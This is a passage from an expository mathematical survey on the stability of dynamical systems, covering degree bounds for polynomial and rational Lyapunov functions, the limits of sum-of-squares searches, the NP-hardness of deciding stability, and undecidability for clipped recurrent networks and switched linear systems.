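For a V of degree four (d = 2), the matrix has 220 rows for 10 variables and 171,700 for 100. The number of distinct entries rises from 24,310 to about 15 billion. According to *Global Stability Analysis of Fluid Flows using Sum-of-Squares* (2011), each step of an interior-point method takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of monomials, so a step in 100 variables takes about 475 million times as many operations as one in 10. When Parrilo and Sturmfels wrote *Minimizing Polynomial Functions* in 2001, the available solvers worked very well on matrices with up to about 500 rows.

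A higher degree also requires many more rows unless there are few variables. In 10 variables, a V of degree 20 needs 167,960 rows, nearly as many as a V of degree four in 100 variables. In two variables, the formula gives only d + 2 rows, so a V of degree 100 needs 52.

### Cubic fields that need ever higher degrees

Ahmadi showed that cubic fields, even homogeneous ones in two variables, have no counterpart to the degree of two that suffices for linear systems. He modified Bacciotti and Rosier's construction, keeping the function V_λ = (x² + y²)(2x² + y²)^λ, with λ positive and irrational, and the polynomials a and b, which are the components of its gradient up to a positive factor. His field is

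dx/dt = −b cos θ − a sin θ, dy/dt = a cos θ − b sin θ,

where θ is now a fixed angle that labels the members of the family. At θ = 0 the field is (−b, a), and the state circulates on the level sets of V_λ. For θ > 0 the direction of motion is turned inward by the angle θ, so every trajectory crosses every level set at that angle. V_λ then changes at the rate −sin θ·(2x² + y²)^(λ−1)(a² + b²), which is negative away from the origin for every θ between 0 and π. All these fields are therefore GAS.

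When θ is small, the trajectories spiral slowly toward the origin. With λ = √2 and θ = 0.01, each turn brings the state only about 6 per cent closer. As in Bacciotti and Rosier's example, the level sets of a Lyapunov function must then nearly match those of V_λ, and no polynomial has exactly these level sets. Polynomials of higher degree can come closer to them, and a smaller θ requires a closer match.

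Ahmadi's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that polynomial Lyapunov functions of degree at most D exist for arbitrarily small θ. A positive power of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function, so we can raise them to powers that all have the same degree. If we then scale each one to have integral 1 over the unit circle, their coefficients are bounded, so some sequence of them with θ tending to 0 converges to a nonzero polynomial W₀. This W₀ never increases along the trajectories of the field at θ = 0. Those trajectories are closed loops, so W₀ must be constant on each one. Bacciotti and Rosier had shown that no such polynomial exists when λ is irrational. Hence, for every D, no polynomial of degree at most D is a Lyapunov function once θ is small enough.

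The proof gives no rate at which the degree must grow, but degrees that suffice are easy to find. If p/q is a fraction close to λ, the q-th power of V_(p/q) is a polynomial of degree 2(p + q), and it decreases along trajectories if the error |λ − p/q| is small compared with θ. For λ = √2, direct calculation shows that the fraction 1 gives a Lyapunov function of degree 4 for angles down to about 0.03, 3/2 gives one of degree 10 down to about 0.005, 7/5 gives one of degree 24 down to about 0.0008, and 17/12 gives one of degree 58 down to about 0.00014. Every member of the family thus has a polynomial Lyapunov function, unlike the planar field of Liu and Fitzsimmons, which has none.

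The result also holds with rational coefficients. Ahmadi takes λ from the successive decimal approximations of π and sets θ = 1/k. To make every coefficient rational, one also has to set tan θ, rather than θ, equal to 1/k and divide the field by cos θ, which changes only the speed of motion.

A Lyapunov function can also need a high degree because trajectories stretch out in many directions. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a homogeneous planar field of degree 7 whose trajectories have eight long arms. A search for a Lyapunov function of degree 2, 4 or 6 fails, but one of degree 8 succeeds. They suggest that the number of arms explains this. On the unit circle, a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N in two variables has at most 2N separate minima, and its level sets reach farthest from the origin in those directions. A homogeneous polynomial whose level sets have eight arms therefore has degree at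 least 8.

### Success at degree four, failure at degree six

It might seem that a search that fails at one degree has also ruled out all lower ones. Ahmadi's second family shows that this is false for homogeneous polynomials. The field is

dx/dt = −x³ sin θ + y³ cos θ, dy/dt = −x³ cos θ − y³ sin θ,

and V = x⁴ + y⁴ has the rate of change −4 sin θ·(x⁶ + y⁶), so V is a Lyapunov function of degree four for every θ between 0 and π. If θ is positive and below about 0.0267, however, no homogeneous polynomial of degree six is a Lyapunov function.

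To see why, let θ tend to 0 again. If Lyapunov functions of degree six existed for arbitrarily small θ, there would be a nonzero limit W₀ of degree six that is constant on the closed curves x⁴ + y⁴ = constant. By homogeneity, W₀ would be a multiple of (x⁴ + y⁴)^(3/2), which is not a polynomial. The same argument excludes every degree that is not a multiple of four, though how small θ must be may depend on the degree. The bound 0.0267 comes from solving a semidefinite program numerically. The program's sum-of-squares condition is exact here, because every nonnegative homogeneous polynomial in two variables is a sum of squares.

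A search over all polynomials of degree at most six includes every polynomial of degree four. Restricting the search to homogeneous polynomials makes the matrices smaller, but each even degree then needs its own test, because the homogeneous polynomials of degree six do not include those of degree four. Trying only the highest degree that a computer can handle may therefore miss a much simpler, lower-degree proof.

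Some degrees need not be tested separately, because every positive integer power of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. If V has degree 4, for example, V² has degree 8 and V³ has degree 12. If V and −dV/dt are sums of squares, so are Vᵏ and −d(Vᵏ)/dt, because a product of sums of squares is a sum of squares. A search at degree 24 therefore also covers degrees 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12, but it requires a larger matrix.

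### Polynomial functions that an SOS search misses

Even at the right degree, the SOS search can fail. The mathematician David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every nonnegative homogeneous polynomial is a sum of squares in only three cases: when it has two variables, when it has degree two, and when it has three variables and degree four. The first explicit example of a nonnegative polynomial that is not a sum of squares came almost 80 years later, from Theodore Motzkin:

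M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

It is nonnegative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, which is x²y². If it were a sum of squares, the squared polynomials could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term could then come only from squaring the xy terms, so its coefficient would be nonnegative, but it is −3.

Such polynomials do not by themselves show that the search misses anything, because another Lyapunov function of the same degree might always satisfy the SOS conditions. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that this is not so. They constructed a planar field of degree five for which V = (x² + y²)/2 satisfies

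dV/dt = −M(x − 1, y − 1).

The right-hand side is zero at the origin and at the states (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and negative everywhere else. None of the last three states is an equilibrium, so V still decreases along every trajectory, and the system is GAS. But M is still not a sum of squares after the coordinates are shifted, so the search rejects this V.

It also rejects every other quadratic function U = x² + c₂xy + c₃y². At the state (0, 2), −dU/dt equals −80c₂, so c₂ ≤ 0. At (2, 2) it equals 288(c₃ − 1), so c₃ ≥ 1. Letting x go to minus infinity along the line y = 1 forces c₂ = 0 and then c₃ ≤ 1. This leaves only x² + y², which was already rejected, so the degree-two semidefinite program has no solution. At degree four, the solver finds a Lyapunov function that meets both SOS conditions.

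For homogeneous fields, raising the degree always closes the gap if a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function V exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo's proof uses a theorem of Claus Scheiderer, which says that if p and q are homogeneous polynomials, both positive away from the origin, then p·q^k is a sum of squares for some whole number k. Apply it to p = −2V·dV/dt and q = V². The function W = V^(2k+2) is a square, and its rate of change satisfies

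−dW/dt = (k + 1)·(−2V·dV/dt)·(V²)^k,

which is a sum of squares. A similar argument works for planar fields that are not homogeneous, provided that the highest-degree part of V is zero only at the origin.

The new function has 2k + 2 times the degree of V, and k may be large. Ahmadi and Parrilo remark that the known bounds for theorems of this kind are typically exponential and "not very encouraging for practical purposes". Their paper left open whether the result extends to all polynomial vector fields.

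### Rational functions always suffice for homogeneous fields

The rational Lyapunov function that Ahmadi and El Khadir guarantee for every stable homogeneous field has a specific form. A homogeneous, continuously differentiable field is asymptotically stable exactly if it has a Lyapunov function

V(x) = p(x)/|x|^(2r),

where r is a nonnegative whole number, |x| is the distance from the origin, and p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r + 2. V itself is homogeneous of degree two, like the quadratic Lyapunov functions of linear systems, which are the case r = 0.

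The proof starts from Lionel Rosier's theorem that every stable homogeneous field has a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function W that is homogeneous of degree two. On the unit sphere, W and −∇W · f are both positive, and since the sphere is closed and bounded, both are at least some δ > 0. Some polynomial C approximates W and its gradient there closely enough that C and −∇C · f are both at least δ/2. Since W takes the same value at x and −x, we can choose C to have only terms of even degree.

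The last step is to extend C from the sphere to the whole space as a homogeneous function of degree two, by multiplying each term of degree 2j by |x|^(2−2j), which equals 1 on the sphere. Putting the terms over a common denominator gives p(x)/|x|^(2r). Both Lyapunov inequalities hold on the sphere, so by homogeneity they hold everywhere else.

Ahmadi had conjectured in his 2011 paper that an approximation on the sphere would also produce a polynomial Lyapunov function. The numerator p does agree with V on the sphere, but it grows faster with distance, and this changes its derivative. On the unit sphere,

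∇p · f = ∇V · f + 2rV·(x · f).

The quantity x · f is positive wherever the state is moving away from the origin. If a better approximation requires a larger r, the last term can outweigh the negative first term at such points. Dividing by |x|^(2r) removes the last term.

For polynomial fields, Ahmadi and El Khadir used Scheiderer's theorem again to show that some rational Lyapunov function of this form satisfies SOS conditions on the numerators of both V and −dV/dt. If the system is stable, one can therefore eventually find such a function by solving semidefinite programs for each numerator degree s in turn, with every r for which 2r < s. The size of the matrices depends on s but not on r, and each program is smaller than the one for a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree s + 2.

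Ahmadi's cubic family also shows that the degree needed for a rational Lyapunov function has no bound in terms of the dimension and the degree of the vector field alone. If numerators of bounded degree were enough for every θ > 0, the denominators would also have bounded degree, since V is zero at the origin. Letting θ tend to 0 would then give a ratio of polynomials that is constant on the closed level curves of V_λ. This ratio would vanish or blow up to an irrational order at some complex point, which is impossible because a ratio of polynomials can only do so to a whole-number order. So for small angles θ the numerator must have a high degree, whatever the denominator.

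In other cases a rational function is much smaller than any polynomial one. Ahmadi and El Khadir took W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²), which also underlies their example with integer coefficients, and let a and b be the components of its gradient multiplied by (x² + y²)². The field

dx/dt = −a sin θ − b cos θ, dy/dt = a cos θ − b sin θ

is homogeneous of degree five, and W is a Lyapunov function for every θ between 0 and π. As θ tends to 0, the trajectories approach the level sets of W, on which no nonconstant polynomial is constant, so the minimum degree of a polynomial Lyapunov function grows without bound. At θ = 0.05, the semidefinite programs found a rational function with a numerator of degree four and a denominator of degree two, while the lowest degree for a homogeneous polynomial was eight.

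Ahmadi and El Khadir left open whether one could compute a bound on the numerator's degree from the coefficients of the field. Such a bound would make stability decidable, as would a computable degree bound for polynomial Lyapunov functions, so the undecidability theorem that Shevchenko and colleagues announced rules it out.

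## Why deciding stability is NP-hard

Ahmadi proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for homogeneous cubic vector fields. His proof translates a logic problem into a polynomial of degree four, and that polynomial into a vector field. In every field constructed this way, either the squared distance from the origin is a Lyapunov function or the origin is not asymptotically stable. A stable field can therefore be hard to recognise even when it has a Lyapunov function this simple.

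### From a formula to a polynomial

The puzzle is *one-in-three 3SAT*. An instance is a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes exactly one literal in every clause true. The problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and is NP-hard. Ahmadi's example has five variables and four clauses:

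(x₁, ¬x₂, x₄), (¬x₂, ¬x₃, x₅), (¬x₁, x₃, ¬x₅), (x₁, x₃, x₄).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that ¬x becomes 1 − x, and let

q(x) = Σ xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² + (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₄ − 1)² + ((1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) + x₅ − 1)² + ((1 − x₁) + x₃ + (1 − x₅) − 1)² + (x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)².

Every term is a square, so q is zero only where all the terms are zero. The terms in the sum are zero only if each xᵢ is 0 or 1, and each of the other four terms is zero only if its clause has exactly one true literal. The zeros of q are therefore the solutions of the puzzle.

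In this example, the first clause requires x₁ + x₄ = x₂ and the last requires x₁ + x₄ = 1 − x₃, so x₂ + x₃ = 1. The second clause then gives x₅ = 0, and the third gives x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The only solution is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A fifth clause (x₃, x₄, x₅) would have no true literal at this solution, so adding it would make the puzzle unsolvable and q positive everywhere.

To make the polynomial homogeneous, Ahmadi adds a variable y and sets p(x, y) = y⁴q(x/y). The terms become xᵢ²(y − xᵢ)² and, for the first clause, y²(x₁ − x₂ + x₄)². When y ≠ 0, p(x, y) is zero exactly when q(x/y) is zero. When y = 0, p equals x₁⁴ + … + x₅⁴, which is zero only at the origin. The case y = 0 needs checking because homogenizing a polynomial can create new zeros. For example, x₁² + (1 − x₁x₂)² is never zero, but its homogeneous version x₁²y² + (y² − x₁x₂)² is zero at (x₁, x₂, y) = (1, 0, 0).

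A homogeneous polynomial is *positive definite* if it is positive everywhere except at the origin. So p is positive definite exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

### From the polynomial to a vector field

Now let x stand for all the variables, including y, and take the field

dx/dt = −∇p(x).

The state always moves in the direction in which p falls fastest. Since p has degree four, the field is homogeneous of degree three. Along every trajectory,

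dp/dt = ∇p · (−∇p) = −|∇p|²,

so p never rises, whether or not it is positive definite.

The proof also needs Euler's identity, x · ∇p = 4p, which follows from differentiating p(cx) = c⁴p(x) with respect to c and setting c = 1.

Suppose p is positive definite. Then x · ∇p is positive away from the origin, so ∇p is nonzero there and p strictly decreases along nonzero trajectories. A positive definite homogeneous polynomial is also radially unbounded. Hence p is a Lyapunov function, and the system is GAS.

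Conversely, suppose that p is not positive definite. If p is negative at some point, then p stays at or below that value along the trajectory starting there. Since p is continuous and zero at the origin, the trajectory cannot converge to the origin. If p is never negative but is zero at some point other than the origin, that point is a minimum of p, so the gradient vanishes there and the point is an equilibrium. In both cases the origin is not GAS.

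The field is therefore stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution. In Ahmadi's example, p is zero at (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and, by homogeneity, at every multiple of this point, so the field has a line of equilibria through the origin. Adding the fifth clause removes this line and makes the system globally asymptotically stable. In general, n variables and m clauses give a field in n + 1 dimensions and a polynomial p with n + m squares, and a computer can write both down quickly.

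This translation turns a yes for the puzzle into a no for stability. Strictly speaking, the NP-hard question is whether the origin fails to be asymptotically stable. Deciding stability is *coNP-hard*, where coNP is the class of problems whose no answers have short proofs. An algorithm that always answers one question correctly also answers the other, so the distinction doesn't affect running time, but it does matter for certificates. A solution of the puzzle is a short proof that the field is not stable. If every stable cubic field had a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm could check, every puzzle without a solution would have a short proof of that fact. NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

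### Three cases in the plane

The family p = x⁴ + y⁴ − cx²y² shows all the possible outcomes. Its field is

dx/dt = −4x³ + 2cxy², dy/dt = −4y³ + 2cx²y.

x²y² is at most (x⁴ + y⁴)/2, with equality when x = ±y, so p is positive definite exactly when c < 2. On the diagonal x = y, the field reduces to dx/dt = (2c − 4)x³.

For c = 1, p = (x² − y²/2)² + ¾y⁴, which is positive definite, so the system is GAS. From (1, 1) the state moves along the diagonal toward the origin with x = y = 1/√(1 + 4t), and its distance from the origin falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 25 units of time.

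For c = 2, p = (x² − y²)², which is zero on both diagonals, and every point on them is an equilibrium. The product xy stays constant along each trajectory, so the trajectory from (2, ½) follows the curve xy = 1 to the equilibrium (1, 1). The origin is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

For c = 3, p equals −1 at (1, 1), and the trajectory from there goes to infinity within a quarter of a unit of time. A trajectory from (0.01, 0.01) takes 2,500 units of time to escape, so the origin is unstable. Trajectories that start on either axis converge to the origin, and simulating only those would make the system look stable.

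The polynomials that come from puzzles are sums of squares, so they are never negative, and only the first two kinds of behaviour occur.

### Where the difficulty lies

The trajectories of these fields are simple. By Euler's identity the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

d|x|²/dt = −2x · ∇p = −8p,

so for a field that comes from a puzzle the state never moves away from the origin. It cannot circulate either, because p falls whenever the state moves.

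Since p is part of the input, there is no need to search for a quantity that decreases along trajectories. The hard part is deciding whether p has a strict minimum at the origin or is also zero somewhere else. With n logical variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and each could give a line of zeros. Ahmadi worked with a Lyapunov function because trajectories of nonlinear fields rarely have formulas that could be matched to a logical problem, while the Lyapunov function p is an explicit polynomial.

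The usual SOS conditions hold whether or not the puzzle has a solution, because for V = |x|², both V and −dV/dt = 8p are always sums of squares. Proving stability this way requires a margin, for example that 8p − ε|x|⁴ be a sum of squares for some ε > 0. A semidefinite program can test this for a given ε, but unless P = NP, any such test of polynomial size must fail to certify some stable fields.

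Any method for proving stability can also be used to prove that a polynomial is positive. If W and ∇W · ∇V are both positive definite, then W is a Lyapunov function for dx/dt = −∇V, so V is positive definite too. Ahmadi applied this to the sum of a homogeneous version of Motzkin's polynomial and (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)³/250. This polynomial is not a sum of squares, so the standard test cannot prove it positive. His search for a quadratic W failed, but he found a W of degree four for which both W and ∇W · ∇V are sums of squares.

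### What strong NP-hardness rules out

The polynomials in the reduction have small integer coefficients, so deciding stability is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide it in time polynomial in the dimension and the magnitude of the coefficients, let alone in the dimension and the number of digits in the coefficients.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still be fast on most vector fields that engineers encounter. Ahmadi and Parrilo note that, even in the worst case, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether trajectories near the origin converge to it exponentially fast for polynomial fields of any degree, because this depends only on the linear part.

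The theorem also requires the dimension to grow. Ahmadi's example has only 32 assignments to try, and a problem with 20 variables has about a million, which a computer can check quickly. For any fixed number of variables, known algorithms decide in polynomial time whether a quartic p is positive definite.

Bhattacharjee (2026) shows in a preprint, *Dissipation Bounds and Hardness in Globally Asymptotically Stable Quadratic Systems*, that settling for an approximate answer does not help much. If a puzzle with n variables has no solution, p is at least |x|⁴/(64(n + 1)²). The minimum of p on the unit sphere is therefore either zero or at least 1/(64(n + 1)²), which is about 1.5 millionths for 100 variables. Ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve a difference of that size. But an algorithm that always estimated the minimum to within less than half of this bound would solve the puzzle, so computing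 such an estimate is NP-hard too.

Even a proof of stability may not make a system's behaviour easy to predict. Bhattacharjee constructs quadratic systems that are always GAS, and the input includes a Lyapunov function and a proof that it is correct. The task is to estimate the largest fraction of its energy (half the squared distance from the origin) that a system can still have at a given time, over all starting states on the unit sphere. The answer lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing one half gives an error of at most one half. According to the preprint, guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is NP-hard.

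### Ten problems

Small changes to the field give hardness proofs for many other questions. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) proves that ten such questions are strongly NP-hard. Nine concern polynomial fields, and the tenth concerns fields built from sines and cosines, which are common in robotics.

| Question | Degree | Field used in the proof |
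|---|---|---|
| Does the origin have a quadratic Lyapunov function nearby? | 3 | −∇p |
| Do all trajectories from some neighbourhood of the origin converge to it? | 3 | −∇p |
| Do all trajectories from the unit ball converge to the origin? | 3 | −∇p |
| Do trajectories that start in the unit ball stay in it? | 3 | −∇p, for any quartic p |
| Do trajectories that start where p ≤ 1 stay there? | 1 | −x, for any quartic p |
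| Are all trajectories bounded? | 3 | −∇p + x |
| Is the origin Lyapunov stable? | 4 | −∇p + (x₁⁴, …, xₙ⁴) |
| Do trajectories that start near the origin avoid a given polytope? | 4 | −∇p + (x₁⁴, …, xₙ⁴) |
| Can a control input make the origin asymptotically stable? | 3 | −∇p plus a control term |
| Is the origin locally asymptotically stable (sines and cosines)? | 4 | −∇p, with each variable in p replaced by its sine |

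When p comes from a puzzle, the origin is always Lyapunov stable under the field −∇p, because the distance to the origin never increases. To show that Lyapunov stability is hard to decide, the reduction therefore uses a different field, which adds the fourth power of each coordinate to the matching component of −∇p. If the puzzle has no solution, the origin is still stable, because near it the degree-six term −|∇p|² outweighs the new degree-seven term in dp/dt, so p still decreases. If the puzzle has a solution, ∇p vanishes along a line through the origin and a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Only the fourth powers act on that line, and they push any state that starts between the origin and that point along the line to infinity, however close to the origin it starts.

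The proof for the control problem uses the same lines of equilibria. The control term has the factor x₁x₂² − x₁²x₂, which is zero at every multiple of a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, so no controller can remove those equilibria.

For the search for certificates, the most important result is that deciding whether a cubic vector field has a quadratic Lyapunov function is NP-hard, even when |x|² is the only candidate that needs testing. If the puzzle has no solution, |x|² is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is −8p. If it has a solution, there are equilibria arbitrarily close to the origin, so no Lyapunov function of any kind exists. The argument also covers every higher even degree, because if |x|² is a Lyapunov function, so are its powers.

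Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that any exact method based on convex optimisation needs programs that grow exponentially with the size of the input. But assuming that P and NP differ implies only that the programs must grow faster than any polynomial.

They expected the same hardness at degree two but left this open. Bhattacharjee gives a reduction to quadratic fields. Let q now be the list of quadratic polynomials whose squares add up to p, and Dq the matrix of their partial derivatives. The system is

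dx/dt = −Dq(x)ᵀy, dy/dt = 2q(x) − y,

with one new variable in y for each polynomial in the list. The terms that contain q cancel in the energy, which falls at the rate |y|². If all the polynomials in q are zero at some x other than the origin, then (x, 0) is an equilibrium. Otherwise the system is GAS. In this reduction too, a polynomial-time algorithm can write down a polynomial of degree four that is a Lyapunov function exactly when the system is stable, and the hard question is whether it strictly decreases.

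### Hard but decidable

For fields of the form −∇p, an algorithm can in principle decide stability, because Tarski's quantifier elimination can determine whether p is positive definite. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, stability is undecidable for homogeneous cubic fields in general. The undecidable cases must therefore include fields that are not of the form −∇p, and whose form does not supply a function that decreases along trajectories.

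The two results also differ in which part of the input must grow. For a fixed dimension and degree, only finitely many vector fields have coefficients with numerators and denominators below a given bound, so a table could list the correct answer for each. Undecidability with both fixed therefore requires arbitrarily long coefficients. Ahmadi's reduction keeps the coefficients short and increases the dimension.

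Quantifier elimination can decide whether a system has a Lyapunov function of a given degree, so the difficulty is NP-hardness rather than undecidability. Later algorithms are much faster than Tarski's, but their worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of variables, which include both the state coordinates and the unknown coefficients of V. In ten dimensions, a quadratic V has 55 coefficients.

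## Undecidability for switched linear systems and recurrent networks

Ahmadi's reduction encodes a finite problem in a vector field, and an algorithm can solve that problem given enough time. A stability problem can be undecidable only if the dynamics can carry out a computation of unlimited length. Long before 2026, researchers had found such dynamics in systems other than polynomial vector fields. Most of these systems move in discrete steps, with the state x followed by f(x) for some map f. The definition of GAS carries over, and a Lyapunov function must satisfy V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state except the origin.

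### A tape in the digits of a number

A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and an endless tape of squares that each hold one symbol. At each step it reads one square and, depending on the symbol and its state, writes a new symbol, moves by at most one square and changes its state. Two real numbers can encode the whole tape, because a real number has infinitely many digits.

Suppose that the symbols are 0 and 1. Take the scanned square and everything to its right as the digits of a number x in base 4, and everything to its left as the digits of y, with the digit 2 standing for the symbol 1. If the tape reads 1, 0, 1 from the scanned square rightwards and 1, 1 leftwards, with zeros beyond, then

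x = 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125, y = 2/4 + 2/16 = 0.625.

The instruction "write 0 and move right" becomes x → 4x − 2 and y → y/4, which gives x = 0.125 and y = 0.15625. The new x has the digits 0, 2 and the new y has the digits 0, 2, 2, as required. Every instruction is an *affine* map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The position of x determines which instruction applies, since x lies between 0 and 1/4 if the scanned symbol is 0 and between 1/2 and 3/4 if it is 1. The digits 1 and 3 never occur, which leaves gaps between these intervals where a continuous map can change from one instruction to another. The internal state is encoded as a whole number added to x.

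Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, used a similar code to build a computer out of a single particle. The particle repeatedly crosses a plane, and the digits of its crossing point encode the tape. Between crossings, parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze its position along one axis, which shifts the digits. Moore then smooths the mirrors into a three-dimensional potential. The particle enters a certain region exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether it will. Prediction therefore fails even when the starting point is known exactly, whereas chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors in the starting point grow.

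Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (1994) that piecewise-linear maps of the plane can carry out any computation. Their one-dimensional construction needed more complicated maps.

### One trajectory and all trajectories

Whether a machine halts on one particular tape depends on a single trajectory, but stability depends on every trajectory, so a machine can halt even though the system that simulates it is unstable. For example, a machine that halts on a blank tape will still do so if we add an internal state in which it moves right forever, provided no instruction leads into that state. But some points of the plane encode the machine in the new state, and the trajectories from those points never settle.

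A proof about stability therefore has to start from a question about all configurations, meaning every combination of an internal state and an infinite tape. A Turing machine is *mortal* if it halts from every configuration. Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a given machine is mortal.

Undecidability of GAS is easy to prove if the map may be discontinuous. The map can simulate the machine while it runs and send every other point directly to the origin, so all trajectories reach the origin if and only if the machine is mortal. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* had already proved the result for discontinuous maps of the plane, using a different kind of machine. The continuous case is harder because the map cannot jump to the origin when the machine halts.

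### Networks with clipped activations

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, solved this problem for systems of the form

x(t + 1) = clip(A·x(t)),

where A is a square matrix with rational entries. The function clip acts on each entry separately. It leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone, replaces larger ones by 1 and smaller ones by −1. This is the update rule of a recurrent neural network with a clipped-linear activation, with A as its weight matrix and with no input and no bias. No algorithm can decide from A whether the origin is GAS, as the control theorist Eduardo Sontag had conjectured. (The theorem is about the class of all weight matrices, not about any one trained network.)

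Near the origin, clipping has no effect, so the system is linear and the eigenvalues of A determine local stability. The difficulty comes from trajectories that start far enough away for clipping to affect them. Global stability remains undecidable even when some power of A is zero, although without clipping such a system would reach the origin in at most n steps.

The proof turns a Turing machine into a matrix in several stages. It begins with compositions of clipped affine maps, which we would now call feedforward networks. The function clip(1 + 2(x − a)/ε) equals 1 when x is at least a and −1 when x is at most a − ε, so it tests whether x has passed a threshold. With enough such tests, a network can select the instruction that applies and carry it out.

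Another coordinate, e, is 0 as long as the state encodes a running machine and positive otherwise. Some trajectory keeps e at 0 forever if and only if the machine runs forever from some configuration. By Hooper's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether such a trajectory exists.

Once the alarm goes off, the trajectory has to end at the origin, and a switch z ensures this. It follows the rule

h(z) = clip(2·clip(z) − clip(2z)),

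which equals 0 for z between 0 and 1/2 and 2z − 1 for z between 1/2 and 1. A switch at exactly 1 stays there. From 0.9 it goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A nonzero e pushes the switch below 1, from where it drops to 0 in finitely many steps, and a further clipped function then sets the other coordinates to 0 as well. The switch also replaces the constants in the affine maps, which the final system cannot have. A constant b becomes b·z, which equals b as long as z = 1. Starting the switch at −1 gives a mirror image of the same motion.

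If the machine is mortal, every trajectory therefore reaches the origin. Otherwise the machine runs forever from some configuration, and starting there with z = 1 gives a trajectory that never reaches the origin. The last stage combines all the layers of the network into one matrix. The state has a block of coordinates for each layer, and the matrix feeds each block into the next and the last block back into the first.

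The dimension depends on the machine, because the number of layers and their widths do. Blondel and colleagues left open whether stability is already undecidable for clipped systems in some fixed dimension. For general continuous piecewise affine maps, they showed that stability is undecidable in three dimensions, while in one dimension it is decidable.

An algorithm can still confirm stability whenever it holds. It first checks the eigenvalues of A, then computes the image of the cube of all states with entries between −1 and 1 after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. If the system is stable, this image eventually lies strictly inside the cube. From then on no clipping occurs, and the linear part brings every trajectory to the origin. Since stability is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm every unstable case.

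Some unstable clipped networks have no cycle away from the origin, so searching for cycles cannot detect every unstable network. If every unstable network had such a cycle, an algorithm could find it by trying each period in turn, and stability would be decidable, which it is not.

Clipped systems can also take extremely long to settle. A linear system in n dimensions that reaches the origin from every starting point in finite time does so within n steps. But for any computable function f, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ, there are infinitely many dimensions n in which some clipped system needs more than f(n) steps to reach the origin, though it always gets there in finite time.

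The problem is easy if A is symmetric. Let λ be the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Clipping never increases the length of a vector, so |clip(Ax)| ≤ |Ax| ≤ λ|x|. If λ < 1, then |x|² is a Lyapunov function, and if λ ≥ 1, the system is not even locally asymptotically stable.

### Switched linear systems

Like clipping, letting the matrix change over time makes a linear system complicated. A *switched linear system* has a finite set of matrices A₁, …, A_m, any one of which may act on the state at each step. The system is stable if every trajectory converges to the origin for every sequence of matrices.

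It isn't enough for each matrix to be stable by itself. Take

A₁ = 0.7·[[1, 1], [0, 1]], A₂ = 0.7·[[1, 0], [1, 1]],

with the rows of each matrix in the inner brackets. Repeating either one brings every state to the origin, because its eigenvalues are both 0.7. But A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue of about 1.28, so alternating between them makes some states grow by about 13 per cent per step.

The *joint spectral radius* ρ measures worst-case growth. It is the limit, as k grows, of the largest value of ‖A‖^(1/k) over all products A of k matrices from the set, where ‖·‖ is any matrix norm. The system is stable if and only if ρ < 1. In the example, each matrix stretches vectors by at most 0.7 times the golden ratio, or about 1.13, and alternating between them attains this rate, so ρ ≈ 1.13.

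Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether all products of two given rational matrices stay bounded, or whether their joint spectral radius ρ is at most 1. Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, which read a word letter by letter and move at random among finitely many states, using a matrix of transition probabilities for each letter. No algorithm can decide whether some word takes a given automaton to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold.

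To turn this into a question about growth, Blondel and Tsitsiklis add a matrix that restarts the automaton. It discards the probability in non-accepting states, divides the rest by the threshold, and returns it to the starting distribution. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and some word is accepted with probability 0.6. Each round of reading the word and restarting multiplies the total by 1.2, so the total grows about sixfold in ten rounds and keeps growing without limit. If no word is accepted with probability above the threshold, no round can increase the total, and all products stay bounded. A final step reduces the set to two larger matrices. One has the original matrices as its diagonal blocks, and the other rotates the blocks so that any original matrix can act next.

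Such a problem can arise even when the state itself, rather than an outside choice, determines which matrix acts. Suppose one matrix acts when a coordinate y is nonnegative and another when it is negative, and add a coordinate v. At each step, v becomes v/4, and y becomes y/2 − v/4 if y was nonnegative or y/2 + v/4 if it was negative. The ratio w = y/v then becomes 2w − 1 or 2w + 1, respectively. If v starts out positive, the signs of y give the binary digits of the initial ratio. The starting point therefore encodes the order in which the matrices act, much as it encodes the tape in Moore's construction. Blondel and Tsitsiklis conclude that it is undecidable whether all trajectories of such a two-part linear system are bounded.

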